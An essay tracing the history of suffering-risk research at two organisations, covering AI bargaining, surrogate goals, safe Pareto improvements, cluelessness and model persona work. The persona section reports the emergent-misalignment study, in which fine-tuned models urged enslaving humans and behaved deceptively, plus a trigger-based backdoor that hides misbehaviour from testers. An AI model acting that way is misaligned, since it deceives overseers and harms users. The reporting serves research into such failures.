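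The larger change is that the conflict is between AIs rather than countries. Tomasik describes countries competing to build an AI, with the harm coming from building it carelessly or as a weapon. In Clifton's agenda, the AIs already exist and bargain with one another, for themselves or for the people they represent. Clifton begins with simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, then turns to the political scientist James Fearon's question of why rational parties go to war when a settlement would spare both of them the losses. Fearon gave three explanations: they cannot trust each other to keep a deal, they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

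Clifton thinks the third explanation is weak for AIs, because they could simulate a war instead of fighting one. In an invented example, two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and the first country would win 60% of the time. On average, fighting leaves the first with 60 − 20 = 40 and the second with 40 − 20 = 20. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let one run decide who gets the territory, which raises their expected gains to 60 and 40.

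AIs may be able to make promises that humans cannot, for instance by reading each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that if two programs play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, neither side can gain by submitting a different program. But the power to commit also helps a bully. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so each has a reason to throw out the steering wheel first, but they crash if both do it at once.

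Clifton also wanted to study these problems in existing machine learning. Two learning agents might agree on a measure of their joint welfare, maximise it together, and punish whichever one breaks the agreement. The harshest punishment, minimising the defector's payoff from then on, deters defection in theory, but Clifton calls it extremely dangerous in practice.

Clifton neither cites nor thanks Tomasik in the agenda, although its bibliography has more than a hundred entries. The acknowledgements do include Carl Shulman, from whom Tomasik had taken much of his case for compromise, and Lukas Gloor, whose notes went into two sections. Tomasik's concern with cooperation could therefore have reached the agenda through colleagues, but Shulman's ideas about it could also have done so without Tomasik's involvement.

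### Surrogate goals

Bargaining matters for s-risks because an AI that wants a concession can threaten whatever the other side values. If the other side cares about preventing suffering, the obvious threat is to cause it. Surrogate goals are a proposal for making such threats harmless.

Suppose an AI that hates suffering changes itself so that it also hates large blue cubes. It makes sure that a threat to build cubes would influence it just as much as a threat to torture people, and that cubes are slightly easier for a blackmailer to build. A rational blackmailer will now threaten to build cubes. The AI gives in exactly as often as it would have before, but if it refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, he builds cubes instead of torturing people.

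Clifton gives a version with numbers. The first figure in each cell below is the target's true payoff and the second is the threatener's.

| | Threat to the real goal | Threat to the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The threatener loses 2 if it carries out a threat against the real goal and 1.9 if it carries out one against the surrogate, so it has a slight reason to choose the surrogate. The target's representative behaves as though it loses 10 when the surrogate is attacked, but the target loses nothing.

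This works only if the threatener believes that the target will treat the surrogate as its own goal, which is hard to show when the target is an AI whose goals nobody can read directly. The target might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. It would give up more at each step, because each new surrogate has to be more tempting to threaten than the last.

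Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work at FRI in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, which was the first published account. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently, and Clifton notes that Werner Raub had discussed changing one's preferences to bring about cooperation as early as 1990. Tomasik does not appear in this history, though he had helped to build FRI.

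### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2021 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In their model, people have representatives play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play it. The people can agree to have them play a different game instead. The change is "safe" if everyone does at least as well as in the original game, however the representatives play, provided their play meets some mild assumptions. The people don't have to decide what a fair deal would be or estimate how likely conflict is.

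An invented example shows what there is to gain. Two AIs each get 5 if they agree and −100 if they go to war, and war has a 1% chance. Each can expect

(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × −100) = 3.95.

Now suppose that they bargain exactly as before, but have agreed to replace war with an outcome worth 2 to each. Each can now expect

(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 2) = 4.97.

Both AIs might bargain harder once failing to agree does less harm. If q is the new chance of disagreement, each AI's expected payoff is 5 − 3q, which falls back to 3.95 only when q reaches 35%. The AIs could therefore become much more stubborn and still do better than before.

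The margin is much smaller if the replacement sometimes fails. At a disagreement rate of 35%, real war becomes more likely than the original 1% if the replacement fails more than about one time in 35. People who would suffer in the war should worry about that even if the AIs do not, so it matters a great deal whether the agreement changes how anyone bargains.

In 2025, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé published a paper on whether each party would choose such an agreement for itself. The players in their model submit computer programs that can read one another and renegotiate. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* illustrates renegotiation with two AIs that have to settle what values to give a successor. One demands half, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but when these clash they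 struggle for control without the device.

The 2025 paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation. It also proves that each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Roughly, no player ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. This removes the most destructive conflicts, but a player can still get a very poor deal, and the paper proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee anything better.

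The result depends heavily on three assumptions. First, players choose their programs independently, so none of them can gain by committing first. Second, they can check how another program would have behaved in other circumstances. Third, they don't expect rivals that refuse to renegotiate to punish them for being willing to do so. DiGiovanni thinks the first assumption may be unnecessary, and lists objections to the third that still need answers.

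DiGiovanni published the agenda in April 2026. It deals mainly with how people or early AIs might rule out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached.

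A subtler problem is telling whether an agreement has made someone more aggressive. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whether or not its rival joins the agreement, but would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the rival would stay out. The prospect of an agreement has then raised its demand, even if the rival never joins. Researchers disagree about whether a workable agreement has to rule this out.

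The Center also plans to test whether current models recommend rash commitments or misunderstand the idea when someone explains it to them. DiGiovanni reports that models were mostly poor at reasoning about it, though useful for some tasks. One reader of the Center's LessWrong post asked for a list of concrete situations in which these agreements would help, a fair request because most of the examples are stylised games. DiGiovanni points to single combat and to "counting coup", the Plains Indian custom of winning honour by touching an enemy, as historical cases in which people replaced a battle with something less deadly.

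DiGiovanni thanks a dozen people for comments or ideas, including Oesterheld, Clifton and Paul Christiano, but not Tomasik. Shulman appears again, as a source for the historical examples.

### Near misses

Tomasik kept writing about AI after FRI hired others to do so. In a later essay on slightly misaligned AI, he argued that an AI with almost the right values could be worse than one with entirely alien values. A paperclip maximiser's goals have little to do with minds. An AI taught to value minds may fill space with them, and a small mistake about what is good for them could then cause suffering on a vast scale. Bringing an AI's values closer to the right ones might therefore make the outcome worse, unless the effort fully succeeds.

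How much this matters depends on how safety work changes the odds. In an invented example, an AI with alien goals causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100, and a fully aligned AI causes none. At first the chances are 80%, 1% and 19%, so expected suffering is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Safety research then cuts the chance of alien goals to 60%, which lowers expected suffering only if the chance of a near miss stays below 1.2%. If that chance stays at 1%, expected suffering falls to 1.6. If it rises to 3%, expected suffering doubles to 3.6, even though the chance of full alignment has risen from 19% to 37%.

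There are good reasons to doubt that near misses are so likely or so bad. Most mistakes in an AI's values might lead to a dull or worthless future rather than a cruel one. Engineers would have a good chance of noticing a gross error, such as a reward with its sign reversed, before the system became powerful, and an AI that is nearly right may also let people correct it. The alternative is not free of suffering either. By Tomasik's own earlier account, a paperclip maximiser might run enormous numbers of suffering subroutines, which would narrow the gap between 1 and 100. Given these objections, the argument is a poor reason to oppose alignment research, but a reasonable one for seeking designs in which small errors do little harm.

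The Center has taken the possibility of a near miss seriously. In 2020 Clifton, without mentioning Tomasik, listed as an open question whether misaligned AI is more likely to be a near miss or to depart completely from human goals. DiGiovanni's guide includes research on reducing near-miss risks among the most robust targeted measures against s-risks.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide also contains the broader claim that aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. This claim can be supported without Tomasik's argument, although it sounds like him. Alignment is not sufficient because perfectly aligned AIs could still fight on behalf of people who are enemies, and it is not necessary because an AI could escape human control and still have no inclination to threaten or torment anyone. The wording is closer to that of a 2022 series on conflict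 between AIs, in which Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni ask when "intent alignment" is not sufficient or not necessary for reducing such conflict. The guide does cite Tomasik, but for the point that s-risk research began only recently.

### Personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's other agenda grew out of a worry that AIs might come to want others to suffer. In its plans for 2021, the Center made malevolence its second focus, after conflict, and proposed to study how an AI could develop a preference for creating suffering. In a 2023 post, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discussed how to make AIs less spiteful even if alignment fails. In 2024 the Center planned to measure such traits in language models.

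Early in 2025, *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) gave a strategic reason for more work of this kind. Many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government institutes and the wider AI safety field, so Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook wanted the Center to build a reputation with those groups by leading in one area of research. Experiments on language models are easier for these groups to use than essays on the ethics of suffering.

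The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* concerns traits that would make a powerful AI more likely to create suffering on purpose, such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. With this agenda, the center shifted from measuring these traits to studying how they emerge and how to steer them. A persona here is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a language model's behaviour, so training that encourages one bad trait might also encourage others.

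In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues found something very similar. They took finished language models and trained them further on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The team called this "emergent misalignment". It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both released in 2024. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the team reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, though even the affected models often behaved normally.

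In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. This suggests that the apparent purpose of the code mattered, not just its flaws. The team also trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, which would hide the problem from anyone who tested the model without that trigger.

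Warncke also wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's persona agenda. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, published by the Center, gives interest in malicious personas as a motive for the Center's work on emergent misalignment. According to the paper, preventing such personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks. The experiment supports the first half of that reasoning, that narrow training can produce unintended malice, but it doesn't show whether a far more capable AI would keep such a trait and act on it at scale.

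This is very different from Tomasik's 2011 essay, where most of the suffering is a by-product of something else. It also bears on a 2017 argument by Max Daniel, who thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI in order to create suffering. In these experiments, a model could become cruel without anyone wanting it to or training it on cruelty. In a follow-up on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in music and architecture, and got misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the original test questions.

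The Center's researchers have also looked for remedies. In "inoculation prompting", they train the model with an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when the model is used. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The same method reduced emergent misalignment. But in 2026, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring the unwanted trait back. They reduced this effect by adding safe examples with ordinary prompts to the training data.

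## Baumann, Vinding and the Center for Reducing Suffering, 2017 to 2026

While the Center on Long-Term Risk was narrowing its research to AI, Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which kept the ethics of suffering among its main subjects. They founded it in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* page. CRS has stayed small. In a fundraising post, it said that four new members had recently joined its existing team of Vinding, Baumann and Alistair Webster.

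Baumann had been involved with FRI before then, though not at first as an employee. In 2017 he wrote that he was in close contact with the institute but neither worked for it nor took money from it. His biography on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page mentions trading at Jane Street Capital and research on cooperative AI at University College London, but no post at FRI. He published some of his posts on the institute's blog and coined the term "surrogate goal", which Clifton took up in 2020.

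Tomasik advises CRS, which wrote on an earlier version of its team page that he "contributes to our research as an advisor". CRS does not identify its founders on either version of the page, and only Baumann and Vinding are named as founders on the forum. Tomasik helped to found FRI, but there is no good evidence that he helped to found CRS.

### From scenarios to risk factors

Baumann's introduction to s-risks (2017, since revised) starts with factory farming. Few people want animals to suffer, but modern technology and demand for cheap meat have produced suffering on an enormous scale. He thinks the same could happen with artificial minds, which might be useful, numerous and hard to sympathise with.

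Like Althaus and Gloor, Baumann argues that the many routes to an s-risk together make one likely enough to take seriously. For each route, he assumes that technology will keep advancing, that it will make vast suffering easier to create, and that powerful people might not care enough to prevent it.

He is less pessimistic than Tomasik. He writes that a person can worry about s-risks and still think a future free of suffering is quite possible. He also doubts that the far future is many orders of magnitude more important than the present.

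Baumann knew Tomasik's work. His suggestions for further reading open with two of Tomasik's essays, and he uses the phrase "suffering subroutines", which Tomasik coined, without crediting anyone, though he credits Bostrom with "mindcrime". He thanks Daniel, Althaus and three others for comments, but not Tomasik. Like Tomasik, he warns that trying to stop technology would only start a fight with people who want its benefits. He could have taken that advice from the essays or from friends at FRI, where it was common.

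In answers to common questions from the same year, Baumann gave a thriving civilisation that runs on suffering subroutines as an example of an s-risk that need not be an existential risk. He counted an uncontrolled AI as both.

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, then sorted the scenarios by how the suffering comes about. An "incidental" s-risk is a by-product of something an agent wants, an "agential" one is harm that an agent intends, and a "natural" one happens without any powerful agent, as suffering does among wild animals. Tomasik's four sources of suffering fit these categories unevenly:

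| Tomasik's source | Baumann's category | What Baumann changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals that settlers spread through space | Incidental | Calls the suffering natural only if no powerful agent is involved |
| Sentient simulations | Incidental | Adds simulations that people run for entertainment |
| Suffering subroutines | Incidental | Treats pain in learning programs as a possible by-product of economic efficiency |
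| Possibilities nobody has thought of | Any of the three | Separates known from unknown s-risks |
| None | Agential | Adds sadism, hatred, revenge and threats |

The agential category is the largest addition, though in 2017 Daniel had already named conflict as a route to s-risks. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has seen any sign of life beyond Earth.

Baumann does not name Tomasik in the typology, but he opens it with the phrase "risks of astronomical future suffering", the title of Tomasik's essay. The current text dates from 2022, though Baumann was already using its three categories in 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which Tomasik had helped to start, later adopted the categories in its own guide and cited Baumann for them.

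By 2019 Baumann had come to think that individual scenarios were too speculative to be a good starting point. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he borrowed an idea from disaster prevention. Bad government does not cause an earthquake, but it makes the damage worse. He proposed four such factors for s-risks:

- technology powerful enough to create suffering on an astronomical scale, especially if it makes space colonisation possible
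- too little effort to prevent s-risks, because of ignorance, competition or indifference
- weak protection against people who want to do harm
- values so far apart that rival groups cannot compromise

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society can often make up for a single failing. For example, if few people care about suffering but politics is fair, those few may still get cheap precautions adopted. Suppose, for illustration, that one factor gives a 1% risk and each further factor triples it, so that four factors give 27%. Removing one factor then cuts the risk by 18 percentage points when there are four, but by only 2 when there are two. On these invented numbers, a broad improvement does the most good when much else has gone wrong.

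He also argues that while strong defences may prevent wars, they protect rulers who torture people at home, because nobody outside can step in. The distances between galaxies might protect every ruler in this way.

Baumann says a comment by Max Daniel inspired the post, and he does not mention Tomasik. He writes that polarisation would prevent "gains from trade" between value systems, which is close to Tomasik's argument for compromise, but economists often use the phrase.

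Althaus and Baumann (2020) examined one of these dangers in detail in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. CRS claims only part of the credit for the article, since Althaus was at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Althaus and Baumann argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such people could do lasting harm if they controlled advanced AI or software copies of human brains. In an appendix, they discuss how much personality matters compared with circumstances and ideology. This matters because keeping cruel people out of power achieves little if the position or the ideology would make almost anyone cruel.

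Baumann collected his work in a 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*. In *New book on s-risks*, he presented it mainly to effective altruists who already cared about the long-term future, and quoted praise from David Pearce. He considers the objection that so many people will try to shape the far future that any effort made today will have no lasting effect. He replies that pioneering work in a neglected field is especially valuable. That is a reason to expect early work to make a large difference to the field, but it doesn't show that the difference will last.

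### Vinding's books

Vinding (2022) recalls in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that he used to be a classical utilitarian who wanted to maximise happiness minus suffering and thought a universe without sentient life would be tragic. Tomasik had given up a similar view in 2006.

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) makes several separate arguments for his later position. One is that happiness may be nothing more than the absence of suffering. If so, an empty universe lacks nothing, and no amount of future happiness can make up for torture. Another is that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so brings about suffering. This is stricter than Tomasik's view, which sets a very high exchange rate between happiness and burning at the stake, but one that a large enough future could meet.

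Vinding also presents a moral realist case for minimising extreme suffering. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Tomasik doubts that such truths exist, which was one of his reasons for not trusting a superintelligent AI to discover the right values. A realist has only slightly more reason for hope, since an AI could know that suffering is bad and not care. Readers who reject realism can still accept Vinding's other arguments.

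Tomasik and Vinding also approach AI differently. Tomasik's early essays feature a single AI that takes over the world and pursues its own goal. In July 2017 Vinding replied to a published conversation between Baumann and Gloor, which began from the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He thought much of the confusion about AI risk came from vagueness about what "intelligence" means. Humans also have language, tools and knowledge built up over generations, and if those explain much of human power, a machine would need more than a clever program to take over quickly.

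The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) says in its *Strategic plan* that it is agnostic about how best to influence advanced AI and that it tries not to focus too narrowly on scenarios such as a rapid takeover by one system.

Vinding turned to politics in *Reasoned Politics* (2022). He proposes that people first reflect on their values and then, as a separate step, work out which policies would serve those values. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *How Can We Best Reduce Suffering?* describes the book as a path towards politics based on ethical reasoning and evidence. Tomasik had written about treaties and global governance, but mostly as ways to avoid an AI arms race. Vinding's latest book, *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), is about personal motivation.

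Vinding dedicated one of his books to David Pearce. A dedication is usually a stronger sign of personal debt than a citation, though it doesn't show which ideas the writer took. Vinding's debt to Tomasik is harder to measure. Vinding cites Tomasik on how to divide effort between the near and the far future, and both have been connected with CRS since its early years. Where they agree about suffering, both may have got the idea from Pearce, who had helped to change Tomasik's mind in 2006.

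### Charity under uncertainty

CRS aims to put future people who want to reduce suffering in a better position, more than to promote any particular policy. It seeks to expand what they know, keep their movement stable and give it healthy norms. It has no preference about whether its own staff or others do the research. This closely resembles advice Tomasik gave seven years before CRS existed.

*Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik, 2013) begins with an argument between Tomasik's past and present selves about whether seat belts are good. Seat belts save lives, but the survivors eat chickens and fish, which is bad. Safer cars also encourage driving and therefore car parks, which leave less room for wild animals to live and die painfully, so perhaps seat belts are good after all. But more driving changes the climate, which may destabilise politics and make compromise harder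 in the far future. The younger Tomasik wants to stop at the known effects and assume that the rest cancel out. The older Tomasik objects that the verdict then depends on where one happens to stop.

His remedy is to look for actions that seem good across many scenarios, such as promoting cooperation, better institutions and philosophical reflection. An altruist in 1800 might have guessed that peace and wisdom would matter two centuries later, even without being able to guess which specific causes would. He leaves economic growth and technology off the list because utilitarians who stress happiness and those who stress suffering both question whether faster technology is good on balance. He calls the approach "punting to the future" because it leaves the hard questions to people who will know more.

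Tomasik thinks people with unusual values like his face a special difficulty, because a wiser humanity might still fill space with life, and therefore with suffering. He still expects wisdom to help, because wiser people should sympathise more with a minority's concerns and better understand the benefits of compromise. The second reason is weak if the minority has little to offer, a problem that also affects his essay on bargaining.

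He also draws a moderate conclusion about research. He would rather have 1,000 papers on future suffering and 1,000 on dung beetles than 1,001 on future suffering and none on dung beetles, because knowledge in one field often helps another.

No document shows that the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) took its strategy from this essay. CRS says that patient philanthropy, or investing money now to give more later, inspired the strategy. But CRS also complains that most long-term research neglects suffering, and it mentions Tomasik's website first among the few exceptions. Some influence is likely, because CRS knew and valued his work in general and he advises the organization.

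The essay has a serious weakness. *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2024) points out that an action can look good in every scenario a person has imagined and still do harm in scenarios nobody has imagined. It adds that the next consideration could overturn the judgement that cooperation or reflection is "robust", just as new considerations overturned each verdict on seat belts.

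### The challenge from cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. A person is clueless when they have no good grounds to say whether an action's long-run effects are better or worse than the alternative's. Philosophers had been discussing the problem since at least 2000, when James Lenman raised it as an objection to judging actions by their consequences.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, describe such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. An action is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set and higher on at least one. In their example, a donor can save one child from malaria, worth 10, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. Suppose the chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants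 the wish, but anywhere from 20% to 80% if the donor saves the child, because nobody knows what a larger population would lead to. The wish scores

1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6.

Saving the child scores between 30 and −60, so neither choice is better overall. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but then saving the child could never be better for future generations than the wish, and the donor would not be clueless about them.)

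"Bracketing" means setting aside the effects one is clueless about. In the version that Kollin and colleagues prefer, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. The two children form such a group, with 10 against 1. Adding future generations would make the comparison unclear, so the donor leaves them out and saves the child. Since people are usually more clueless about distant effects than immediate ones, the method favours near-term work.

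A defender of long-term work might answer that some events, such as extinction, are easier to evaluate because they would permanently fix the course of the future. Kollin and colleagues reply that attempts to influence such events can still backfire. For instance, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and publicising a danger might give ideas to people who want to cause it.

The effects of near-term work aren't always clear either. If people eat less meat, fewer farmed animals suffer, but the land might then support more wild animals, whose lives may be even worse. Bracketing gives no ranking here, because the change is good for the farmed animals and bad for the wild ones, and nobody knows how the two effects compare. This is awkward for anyone who shares Tomasik's concern for wild animals, because many ordinary ways of helping people or farmed animals also affect wild animals.

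Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé wrote the paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which mainly researches AIs that do not exist yet. If bracketing is right, the usual reason for that research, its effect on a vast future, no longer counts. Supporters of the research would have to show more predictable benefits.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, goes further and rejects Tomasik's remedy by name. He agrees that peace and reflection would have been good bets in 1800. But he argues that the next two centuries on Earth depended on fairly familiar social and economic forces, while the long-run future may depend on things like superintelligent AIs colonising space, so a strategy that worked over those two centuries may fail over the long run.

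DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to "capacity-building", which covers most of what CRS does. Building a movement may attract the wrong kind of attention, and even saving money or doing quiet research may lead people to pass over a better opportunity. He claims only that nobody can tell whether these harms outweigh the benefits. This is the clearest documented use of Tomasik's 2013 essay in later research, and DiGiovanni treats the essay as an example of an approach that fails.

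Vinding offers two replies in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and in an earlier essay that it follows. He doubts that people are completely clueless, but assumes for the sake of argument that they are. Suppose someone has 95% credence in the view that all consequences count, and 5% in the view that only those they can realistically assess count. Vinding argues that if the first view provides no guidance, they should follow the second.

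Whether this works depends on how the two views combine. Suppose that on the first view, an action might be anywhere from 100 worse to 100 better than doing nothing, while on the second it is 10 better. Adding the weighted scores gives

The result ranges from (0.95 × −100) + (0.05 × 10) = −94.5 to (0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × 10) = 95.5.

The person is as clueless as before. Vinding's answer requires them to use the second view as a tiebreaker, only when the first provides no guidance. He describes it this way, but someone with 95% credence in the first view may want a reason to set it aside so completely.

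Vinding notes that Tomasik already divides his efforts in a similar way. Tomasik, the writer who did most to draw attention to suffering in the far future, devotes at least 40% of his resources to reducing suffering in the near term. He considers this division rational for someone with more than one set of goals.

Vinding also sketches two models of a limited horizon. In one, where population grows steadily and distant effects count for less, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In the other, where growth is faster as humans spread into space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. Even at the speed of light, settlers could not cross the Milky Way in that time. Under either model, CRS could keep working on institutions, moral concern and the early development of AI, but suffering across many galaxies would hardly count.

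His second reply appeals to virtue rather than consequences. He argues that a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people should do so, whatever the effects in a million years, because a compassionate person would. Virtue can also be a reason to help more effectively, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10. This argument gives strong reasons to help when the suffering is in plain view, but much less guidance to a researcher choosing between a paper on AI conflict and one on factory farming, since a compassionate person could write either.

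The argument has continued in 2026. A reader called Magnus, probably Vinding, suggested to DiGiovanni that some rules of thumb may still do slightly better than nothing. DiGiovanni answered that nobody knows enough to say even "slightly better". In June, DiGiovanni (2026) restated his case in *Cluelessness* and asked for criticism. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive objection.
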